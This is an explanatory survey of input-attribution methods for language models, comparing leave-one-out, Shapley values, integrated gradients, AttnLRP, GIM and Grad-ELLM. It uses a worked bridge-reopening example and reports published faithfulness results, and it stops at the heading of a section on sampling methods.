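# Gradient, learned and sampling-based attribution for language model outputs: cost, determinism and agreement

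## What does it mean to attribute a language model's answer to its input?

Input attribution scores the parts of a prompt by how much each one contributed to the text that a language model produced from it. A prompt may hold a question, retrieved documents, an earlier conversation or the model's own intermediate reasoning. *Week 7* of Bau Lab's course notes on interpretability lists debugging and bias detection among the uses of such scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used them to check generated statements, prune long contexts and find text that an attacker had planted.

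Gradient methods compute the scores from derivatives of the output, sampling methods compute them from random deletions, and learned attribution heads are small modules trained in advance to produce them. All three depend on a decision about what the scores should measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, traces many disagreements between methods to such decisions, which users rarely see.

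### From probabilities to f(v)

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. The probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a question Q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

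Take an invented prompt that asks "When does the bridge reopen?" and supplies four sentences:

- A: "The bridge reopens on May 12."
- B: "Traffic can cross the bridge again from May 12."
- C: "May 12 is the reopening date for the bridge."
- D: "The council writes dates with the day first, as in 3 April."

If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.92 and gives "May" a probability of 0.985 after "12", its answer "12 May" has a probability of about 0.91.

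Attribution by removal holds this response fixed and changes the context. Each part of the input that is to receive a score is a source, and a binary vector v has one entry per source: 1 keeps the source, 0 removes it. The score of the fixed response under v is

$$f(v) = \log p(R \mid \mathrm{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

where ABLATE(C, v) is the context without the sources marked 0. To compute f(v), one feeds the altered prompt and the old response through the model together, in a single forward pass, and adds up the log-probabilities of the old tokens. The model writes nothing new.

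Sources differ in how they define f(v) and code the vector. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define f(v) as the probability itself. Captum, an open-source attribution library, offers both the probability and its logarithm, with the logarithm as the default (*LLM Attribution Classes*, Captum documentation). Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use 1 for a removed token rather than a kept one, so their all-zeros vector represents the full prompt.

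For the bridge example, suppose that any one of A, B and C is enough to supply the date, and that D makes the wording "12 May" likelier whatever else is present. Counting f from its value for the empty context,

$$f(v) = 4 \cdot \max(v_A, v_B, v_C) + 1.2 \cdot v_D$$

Shifting the zero point in this way doesn't change the difference between any two contexts. With natural logarithms, a gain of 4 multiplies the probability by about 55, and a gain of 1.2 multiplies it by about 3.3. If the model gives "12 May" a probability of 0.5% with no sentences, the numbers are as follows.

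| Sources kept | v (A, B, C, D) | f(v) | Probability of "12 May" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| D | 0001 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| A | 1000 | 4.0 | 27% |
| B | 0100 | 4.0 | 27% |
| A, B | 1100 | 4.0 | 27% |
| A, B, C | 1110 | 4.0 | 27% |
| A, D | 1001 | 5.2 | 91% |
| A, B, D | 1101 | 5.2 | 91% |
| A, C, D | 1011 | 5.2 | 91% |
| B, C, D | 0111 | 5.2 | 91% |
| A, B, C, D | 1111 | 5.2 | 91% |

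The table omits five of the 16 subsets, which follow the same rule. C alone, A with C, and B with C each score 4.0, and B with D and C with D each score 5.2.

### Output, unit and removal

Defining f(v) requires choosing which output to explain, what counts as one source, and what it means to remove a source.

A long answer contains many claims, and the log-probability of the whole answer combines them into one number. *ContextCite* can therefore also score a selected statement, meaning any contiguous run of response tokens, by its probability given the context, the question and the response up to that point. Even a single token, the shortest such span, reflects several decisions. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Common gradient scores for "barking" tend to put most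 weight on the last word of the prompt, "from", which explains the "-ing" form but does little to explain the choice of verb.

Their remedy is to explain the model's output for the chosen token minus its output for a foil, an alternative token that the model could have produced. The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses the same comparison as a difference of logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, where a rule identifies the word that forces the correct form. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores matched that word better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. These tests cover agreement and similar rules in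 short sentences, so the results apply to factual answers only by analogy. In the bridge example, contrasting "12" with "May" as the first token should highlight D, and contrasting "12" with "14" should highlight the sentences that give the date.

Scoring a fixed wording is also a choice. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) discusses a model that gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source makes the model write "3,475,000 meters" instead, the probability of the original words falls even though the claim is the same. D's 1.2 is of this kind, since without D the model may write "May 12". Generating a new answer for every subset and grading its content avoids this effect. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes such a score, with a language model as the judge. If the judge ignored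 date formats, D would get no credit.

The choice of unit matters just as much. Sources can be tokens, sentences, passages or whole documents, and *ContextCite* mostly uses sentences. Sources can also be text the model wrote itself. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also scores parts of the intermediate "thoughts" that some models write before the final response. Scores for small units do not necessarily add up to the score for a larger unit that contains them. If A, B and C formed one paragraph in the bridge prompt, removing that paragraph would lower f by 4, although removing any one of the three sentences does not lower f. Smaller units also increase the number of possible subsets of sources. Four sentences give 16 subsets, and the 98-sentence context that *ContextCite* uses as an illustration gives 2^98, or about 3 × 10^29.

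*ContextCite* removes a source by deleting its tokens, and mentions a placeholder as an alternative. Yin and Neubig set the source to zero in the model's input. Liaw and colleagues remove a token gradually by reducing the attention it can receive. They report "no consensus" on how to implement such partial removal, and warn that some implementations break the mathematical property their error guarantee depends on. Bau Lab objects that the altered text may look unnatural, and that a model's behaviour on it may differ from its normal operation. This objection applies to most of these methods.

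Sarpong and Commey explain that removing a feature can mean either replacing it with a reference value or averaging over the values it would plausibly take given the features that remain. The two procedures agree only when the features are independent. Sentences A and B are far from independent, because a reader who has B can guess roughly what A contained. Averaging over plausible replacements would therefore restore much of A's content, while deleting A would not.

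### Influence is different from support

A citation in an ordinary report points to evidence for a claim, while the attribution scores discussed so far measure what influenced the model. Worledge and colleagues call the first kind corroborative attribution and the second contributive. Corroboration is a relation between a text and a claim, which one can test by looking for an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or a passage that logically implies the claim. It doesn't depend on the model, so if another model gave the same answer, the same passages would corroborate it. Contribution does depend on the model, because it concerns what that model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, where removing a source means retraining the model. *ContextCite* applies the idea to the prompt, where removing a source takes one more forward pass.

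Support and contribution differ in the bridge example. A, B and C each support the claim that the bridge reopens on 12 May and D does not, yet D is the only sentence whose removal changes f. When a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but a contributive method can still identify the misread sentence. When a model answers from knowledge it acquired in training, the context may contain perfect evidence that had no effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conjectured that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that contributed to it do not also support it, and found that showing a model its influential sources improved its checks of its own statements.

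### The leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value

Four sentences give sixteen values of f, which are too many to report, so a method has to condense them into one number per source. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Two summaries are common in the literature on prompts.

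The leave-one-out effect is the change in f when exactly one source is removed from the full input:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(\text{all sources}) - f(\text{all sources except } i)$$

Covert and colleagues connect this kind of reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one. For d sources it takes d forward passes beyond the one for the full prompt. In the example,

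- A: f(1111) − f(0111) = 5.2 − 5.2 = 0
- B: f(1111) − f(1011) = 5.2 − 5.2 = 0
- C: f(1111) − f(1101) = 5.2 − 5.2 = 0
- D: f(1111) − f(1110) = 5.2 − 4.0 = 1.2

The four effects add up to 1.2, but the full context raised f by 5.2. The difference of 4 is the entire contribution of the date.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Put the sources in a random order, add them one at a time to an empty context, and record how much f rises when source i arrives. The average rise over all orders is its Shapley value. Written as a sum over subsets S that do not contain i, with f(S) for the score when only the sources in S are present,

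$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all d sources. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order.

Sentence A raises f only when it is added before both B and C, so the set of sentences already present must be either empty, with weight 1/4, or D alone, with weight 1/12. In both cases f rises by 4, so A's Shapley value is 4 × (1/4 + 1/12) = 4/3, or about 1.33. B and C have the same value. D adds 1.2 in every order, so its value is 1.2, and the four values sum to 5.2.

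Patel and colleagues set out four requirements: the scores sum to the value of the full set, interchangeable sources get equal scores, a source that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. Calculating it exactly for an arbitrary f requires evaluating every subset of the sources, and few prompts are small enough for that.

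### Is zero the right score for a sentence with two copies?

A leave-one-out score of zero correctly measures the effect of deleting A alone from the full prompt. The probability of "12 May" stays at 91%, so a user who wants to shorten the prompt by one sentence can safely drop A. But the zero doesn't show that A is irrelevant. If we added a sentence about the weather that changes f in no subset, it would also score zero, even though A on its own raises the probability from 0.5% to 27%. Deleting all three sentences with a score of zero lowers the probability from 91% to 1.7%.

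*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions. The first is whether one region of a document is necessary, meaning that the answer changes when that region is removed. A is not necessary in this sense. The second is whether the answer depends on the fact, meaning that it changes when every statement of the fact is removed. Removing A, B and C together lowers f by 4. The third is which copy the model actually used, and no combination of removals can settle this. If f is the same whichever copy survives, the measurements are equally consistent with a model that used A alone but would have used B if A were missing, and with a model that used all three.

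Copies are common enough for this to matter. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. In a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, Yuan and colleagues found that 19.5% of the questions in their test sample had a required fact repeated outside the location marked as the evidence. In a larger pooled sample, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions on financial reports. A language model did the annotation. Two human reviewers rechecked part of it and found that most of the errors were missed copies, which would put the overall rate nearer a third.

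The same team then measured how the copies affect removal tests. They gave four models six pages that included the marked evidence and at least one copy, and covered lines of text with grey boxes (or, for the one text-only model, replaced them with a mask token). When they covered the marked evidence, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, but when they covered every known instance of the fact, 20–53% did. So for 41–56% of the correct answers, covering only the marked evidence made it look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. These shares are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, from documents selected because they contained copies, and two of the four models failed a validity check set in advance. Still, the effect appeared in all four models, and covering random lines of equal area changed far fewer answers.

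Leave-one-out scores can also fail when the sources are cooperating AI agents rather than documents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scores collapse when each agent has an identical clone, because the clone does the missing agent's work. In one case with redundancy, a role with a reference score of 3 received 0, and another role's score fell from 11 to 8.

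A Shapley-style division avoids the zeros but splits the date's value of 4 among the three sentences that state it. Each gets 1.33, hardly more than the 1.2 for a sentence about date formats. A ranked list would show four sources of roughly equal weight without showing that three of them are interchangeable. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar dilution when they ran *ContextCite*'s method on their documents. A marked passage with copies received about a third of the score of a passage without copies, and all the copies together received about as much as one passage without copies. Equal division also rewards duplication if publishers are paid according to the scores, which is the use Patel and colleagues have in mind for search engines. If the publisher of A adds a second copy, each of the four date sentences gets 1.0, and the publisher's share rises from 1.33 to 2.0.

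So the right score depends on its use. A score of 0 is right for measuring the effect of removing a single sentence, and 1.33 is right for dividing a fixed reward among contributors. A score of 4 is right for judging whether the answer depends on the document at all, and it applies to A, B and C as a group.

### Three families of methods

Gradient attribution uses the derivative of the output with respect to the numerical representation of each input token. One backward pass through the model computes these derivatives for all tokens, so the simplest versions do not require removing any input. The derivative describes how the output responds to a very small change, whereas deleting a sentence is a large one, so Yin and Neubig treat gradient scores as an approximation to what erasing a token measures directly. More elaborate versions compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that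 represents absent information, so they again depend on how removal is defined.

Sampling-based attribution measures f(v) for a random selection of the possible vectors and estimates each source's score from the results. The score may be a Shapley value or a coefficient of a surrogate model, a simple formula fitted to predict f(v) from v. *ContextCite*, for example, uses a linear surrogate. These methods measure what happens when sources are actually removed, but they require one forward pass per sampled vector and must repeat the sampling for every new answer.

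A learned attribution head moves that computation to a training phase. Someone runs ablations on many examples once and trains a small module to predict their effects from signals the model already produces as it generates text. In AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, these signals are the weights of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next computation. AT2 learns one coefficient per head and can then score a new answer without further ablations. It learns from how removals change the probability of a fixed text, so its training data already reflect choices about what output to measure, what units of the input to remove and how to remove them. A user who scores a new answer inherits those choices.

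## How do gradient methods score the input, and where do they fail?

A language model first replaces each input token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Every later step is arithmetic on such lists, so gradient methods can differentiate the output with respect to the embeddings.

### One backward pass, one score per token

The calculation starts with the same forward pass as a removal test, which gives the log-probability s of the fixed response. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from s through every layer to the embeddings. For input token i with embedding e_i, the result is a vector

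$$g_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}$$

Each entry of g_i is the rate at which s would change if the matching entry of e_i rose slightly.

To rank tokens, one still has to reduce each vector to a number. Saliency takes its length, measured either way:

$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_c |g_{i,c}| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_c g_{i,c}^2}$$

Input × gradient takes the dot product with the embedding:

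$$g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_c g_{i,c}\, e_{i,c}$$

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) applies both to language models in Yin and Neubig's contrastive form.

The two reductions can disagree completely. Saliency measures how sensitive s is to a change of the embedding in any direction. Input × gradient estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, assuming that the slope stays constant. For example, a hypothetical token with embedding (2, 1.5) and gradient (0.3, −0.4) has a saliency of 0.7 under the L1 norm or 0.5 under the L2 norm, but its input × gradient score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A sentence's score is usually the sum of its tokens' scores.

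### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness of relying on a single slope with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then saturates, staying at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2 its gradient is therefore zero, and so are both scores for x.

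Their remedy is to average the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output. To score a token, one applies the formula to each entry of its embedding and sums the results.

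The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over m points on the path approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ.

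Other paths from x′ to x also satisfy completeness but give different scores. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. The Shapley value instead averages the scores over many paths, which change the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time in every possible order.

### The bridge prompt as a smooth function

The bridge example has values of f only for sentences that are present or absent, and a gradient needs values in between. The multilinear extension supplies them. It treats each v_i as the probability of keeping sentence i and takes the average of f over the resulting random contexts:

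$$F(v) = 4\,[1 - (1 - v_A)(1 - v_B)(1 - v_C)] + 1.2\, v_D$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one date sentence survives. The derivative for A is 4(1 − v_B)(1 − v_C), which is zero when B and C are both present, so the gradient at the full input is (0, 0, 0, 1.2). These values are also the leave-one-out effects, because F is linear in each v_i separately and its slope therefore equals the effect of removing the sentence entirely.

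Integrated gradients from the empty context sets all four entries to α and integrates each derivative as α goes from 0 to 1. A's derivative is now 4(1 − α)², which integrates to 4/3. The scores are (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 1.2), which add up to 5.2 and equal the Shapley values.

This equality holds for any f. Suppose each sentence arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. If A arrives at moment α, each other sentence has already arrived with probability α, and A's average contribution is the derivative of F at the point where all entries are α. Averaging over α is therefore the same as averaging over all orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does.

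The number of steps affects the date sentences but not D, whose slope is constant. With the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use, which ends at the full input, the scores are:

| Steps | A, B and C (each) | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 4.08 |
| 20 | 1.24 | 1.2 | 4.91 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 5.18 |
| exact integral | 1.33 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

One step gives input × gradient. With five steps D still ranks first, and the scores miss about a fifth of the total.

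### Why a real model does not return Shapley values

The multilinear extension is only one of many ways to fill the space between the sixteen contexts. Consider

$$G(v) = 4 \cdot \max(v_A, v_B^2, v_C^2) + 1.2\, v_D$$

G agrees with F on every subset of sentences because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so removing sentences could not distinguish them. But between the endpoints of the path, α is larger than α², and A alone determines the maximum. Integrated gradients therefore gives (4, 0, 0, 1.2), while the Shapley values are still 4/3 each for A, B and C.

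In a real model, the values between "present" and "absent" depend on how the trained network responds to vectors that lie between embeddings, and that response need not be multilinear. Sundararajan and colleagues show how integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ, using the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each variable. They consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

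The endpoints also differ, because deleting a sentence shortens the prompt, while setting its embeddings to zero leaves the prompt the same length. The scores add up to the difference in log-probability between the original prompt and the zeroed one, which may not be 5.2.

### Saturation in the log-probability

Language models have a further source of flatness at the output. Write z_k for the logit of token k and p_k for its probability. The gradient of the log-probability of a chosen token y is

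$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla (z_y - z_k)$$

The gradient weights each alternative token by its probability, and these weights sum to 1 − p_y. In the bridge answer, the sum is 0.08 for "12" and 0.015 for "May". The gradient therefore shrinks as the model becomes more certain, and the less certain token tends to dominate the total for the response.

If "May" is the main rival to "12" as the first token, it accounts for most of the 0.08, and the gradient mainly reflects D. When the date sentences are present, "14" has almost no probability, so the effect of those sentences barely shows in the gradient. Explaining the difference in logits between "12" and "14" removes the small weight. Yin and Neubig's grammar tests support using such contrasts, but a contrast at the output cannot restore a slope that has vanished deeper in the network.

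Integrated gradients can pick up slopes from earlier on the path, but its benefit on language models is uneven. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) compared gradient methods on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The highest-scoring tokens were replaced one by one with a space token, and the methods were compared by the average fall in the model's output relative to its original value. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, integrated gradients produced a larger fall than input × gradient on four of the seven models and a smaller one on three.

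### AttnLRP

Another group of methods changes the rules of the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes the basic rule. For activations a_i and weights w_ij,

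$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Each input to a unit gets a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1, their shares are 6/5 and −1/5. If they contribute 6 and −5.9, the sum is 0.1 and the shares become 60 and −59. A variant of the rule therefore adds a small constant ε to the denominator.

Transformers also multiply activations with each other, and the basic rule doesn't cover that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to attention layers. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the result is input × gradient with altered derivatives for products, normalisation and activation functions, and ordinary derivatives for linear layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the compact form

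$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where z is the output, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the tilde marks the altered gradient. *AttnLRP* puts the cost near that of one backward pass.

Each change corrects a specific error in the accounting:

- **Products.** For x · y, input × gradient gives xy to x and xy to y, twice the actual output. Dividing the gradient by 2 gives each of them xy/2, which is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.
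- **Normalisation.** A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the whole input leaves the output unchanged (apart from a small stabilising constant). It follows that the input × gradient scores at such a layer sum to zero, however large the logit is. If one treats the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass, the scores add up to the output again.
- **Activation functions.** AttnLRP passes relevance through unchanged. In gradient terms this replaces the slope g′(x) with the ratio g(x)/x. If 1 − ReLU(1 − x) were an activation function, its slope at x = 2 would be 0 but its ratio would be 1/2, and multiplying by x would give the correct score of 1.

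AttnLRP applies a first-order Taylor expansion to the attention softmax, which amounts to input × gradient at that step. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts this with CP-LRP, a variant that sends no relevance through the attention weights.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and report that its scores were more faithful than those of existing methods. Edin and colleagues also found that AttnLRP beat input × gradient and integrated gradients on FEVER for all five models where they report its results.

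The altered rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues require the scores to be the same, and they showed that LRP violates this requirement. Under the rule for products, for example, the scores depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Treating x · y · z as one product of three factors gives each factor a third of the result, while computing (x · y) first and then multiplying by z gives x and y a quarter each and z a half.

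### Softmax compensation and GIM

Copies cause a similar problem in the attention mechanism. At each position, an attention head computes a score a_j for every available position j. The softmax converts these scores into weights s_j that sum to 1, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors, which carry their content. When one score falls, the softmax shifts the lost weight to the other positions. If those positions hold similar content, the head's output hardly changes. In Edin and colleagues' illustration, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, and removing both changes it to 0.

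The gradient has the same blind spot. Let c_j be the derivative of the model's output with respect to the weight s_j. Edin and colleagues' formula for the gradient with respect to the score simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \left( c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k \right)$$

A position's score has a positive gradient only if its content contributes more than the weighted average. Suppose a head gives weight 1/3 to each of the sentences A, B and C, and each has a contribution of c = 4. The average is also 4, so all three gradients are zero.

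This zero applies only to the attention scores and the query and key vectors that produce them. Gradients also flow back through the value vectors, where A receives s_A · c_A = 4/3. A real model can therefore give nonzero input × gradient scores to three identical sentences, unlike the multilinear extension. The gradient misses only the part of each sentence's influence that comes from attracting attention.

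To look for compensation in practice, Edin and colleagues selected cases in which several positions contributed to the output, then removed the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both generally had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They calculated these effects within the attention step, without rerunning the whole model, to keep other components from compensating too. The result therefore applies to individual attention steps, not to final answers.

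GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. Like earlier methods, it treats the scaling factor of normalisation layers as a constant and halves the gradient at products. The third change is new. GIM leaves the forward pass as it was, but for the backward pass it recomputes the softmax attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. Positions with different content then get more weight, and the terms no longer cancel exactly. If A, B and C have weights of 0.33 each and an irrelevant position has 0.01, A's gradient is about 0.013. At temperature 2 it is about 0.035. If every position held the same content, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

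The table shows how much the output falls on FEVER after removing the top-ranked tokens. Higher values are better, and a dash marks combinations that Edin and colleagues do not report.

| Model | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.06 | 0.32 | – | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
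| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GIM is well ahead of input × gradient on all seven models, but only slightly ahead of AttnLRP on two, level with it on two and behind it on one. Across six datasets, GIM had the best score for most combinations of model and dataset. Its changes to normalisation and products alone produced a substantial gain on every model. Adding the softmax change improved the scores further on most models, but sometimes made them worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues could not explain this exception. They also concede that the temperature alters the backward pass in several ways, so they can't show that correcting for compensation is what improved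 the scores. They chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and one other dataset, so the table's row for that model isn't an independent test.

Edin and colleagues defend this extra credit for copies with the example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot would kill, both are responsible, even though removing one of them would not change the outcome. Edin and colleagues would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after another is removed. In the bridge prompt, A, B and C would all get credit if the model used all three, but a copy that it would use only if another were removed would get none.

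### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM reads the attention layers directly, so it does not need to follow the gradient back to the embeddings. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, start from the output of an attention layer at the position where the model is about to write its next token. That output is a sum of value vectors v_i with weights λ_i. They take the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each entry, or channel, of the output, call it w_c, and score token i as

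$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

They then sum the scores over a selection of layers.

Grad-ELLM also changes the weights. A softmax tends to put nearly all of its weight on a few tokens, so Grad-ELLM instead rescales the raw similarities between the query and the keys to run from 0 to 1. Similarities of 8, 6 and 2 become softmax weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.67 and 0. This is meant to bring out tokens that received little attention but resemble the one that received the most, since they probably carry similar information. For copies, this could help in much the same way as GIM's higher temperature.

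The evidence for this change is weak. When Huang and Chan deleted or inserted tokens in order of their scores, the version with ordinary softmax weights did better on average on Llama 3.1 8B and about equally well on Mistral 7B. Grad-ELLM did better on average under one of the two new measures they propose in the same paper, but they chose the number of layers that performed best for each model and dataset. The rescaled weights also mean that the scores no longer add up to the logit, even approximately.

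### Baselines, and inputs that match no text

Integrated gradients divides the difference in F between the input and a baseline, so its scores change with the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the bridge prompt keeps every sentence at half strength, v = (½, ½, ½, ½). F is already 4.1 there, because at least one date sentence is likely to remain. The other 1.1 is divided among the sentences, with A, B and C getting 0.17 each and D getting 0.6. D now scores more than three times as high as any date sentence, whereas each date sentence scored higher than D when the baseline was the empty context.

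For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input, but justify it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that one can read the scores as shares of the prediction. This baseline gave sensible results on their own text models, which predate today's large transformers. In a translation model, the scores attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning", and in a question classifier they exposed the name "charles" as a spurious cue for yes/no questions.

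Integrated gradients with few steps may be inaccurate on newer models, many of which normalise each token's vector before the first attention layer. The normalisation almost entirely undoes the effect of, say, halving all the embeddings on the path to zero. Much of the change in the output may therefore occur near the zero end of the path, where a coarse sum has few points. Comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) would reveal such an error. Published comparisons often use few steps. Huang and Chan used 16, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five.

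The baseline can instead be a real text. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual prompt, meaning a similar prompt with a different correct answer, to attribute a model's output to its internal components. For the bridge prompt, the counterfactual might have "14" wherever the original has "12". Input × gradient then becomes the gradient multiplied by the difference between a token's embeddings in the two prompts, so every unchanged token scores zero. This is useful for explaining why the model wrote "12" and not "14", but D can't get any credit because it is the same in both prompts.

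With a counterfactual baseline, both ends of the path are real text, but the points between them are still embedding mixtures that match no token and never appeared in the model's training. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model and paths defined by a generative model. They also mention averaging over baselines from the training data, which is the idea behind expected gradients. Each alternative replaces one assumption with another, so they ask researchers to report the baseline and the path along with the scores.

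### Norms and signs

Saliency discards the sign of the gradient. If the bridge prompt also contained an outdated sentence that gave the date as 14 May, that sentence would lower the probability of "12 May", yet saliency could rank it as high as A. Grad-ELLM's ReLU would set its score to zero, making it indistinguishable from an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Input × gradient and integrated gradients can give it a negative score. However, signed scores can cancel out when summed over a sentence's tokens, while summing norms favours long sentences because norms are never negative.

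*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) links the meaning of a score's size and sign to completeness. With integrated gradients of the log-probability, a token with a score of −0.7 accounts for a drop of 0.7 in log-probability relative to the baseline. A saliency score of 0.7 can't be interpreted this way and is useful only for ranking tokens.

The gradient norm sometimes ranks tokens better than input × gradient. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the top-ranked tokens of a text and had a second model fill the gaps to change the prediction of a fine-tuned Gemma-2b. They started by masking 10% of the tokens and raised the share until the prediction flipped or they reached 50%. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average share masked was 33.5% for the L1 norm, 40.5% for input × gradient and 44.6% for random scores, with the smallest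 of their three editing models. On longer film reviews, the averages were 29.1%, 36.1% and 43.8%. On news topics, all three were close to 43 or 44%. Huang and Chan's new measures show almost no difference between the two gradient methods. Averaged over five datasets, the scores for saliency and input × gradient differ by less than 0.005 on both Llama and Mistral.

Integrated gradients did no better than random in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, at 45.7% on SST-2. Possible reasons include their use of five steps and the way they contrasted the chosen token with the foil. For saliency and input × gradient, they differentiated the gap between the two tokens. For integrated gradients, they computed one set of scores for the chosen token and another for the foil, rescaled each set to length 1 and subtracted one from the other, which destroys completeness. KernelSHAP, a sampling method they treated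 the same way, was also close to random, at 44.1%.

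## How do sampling methods estimate influence, and how many samples do they need?

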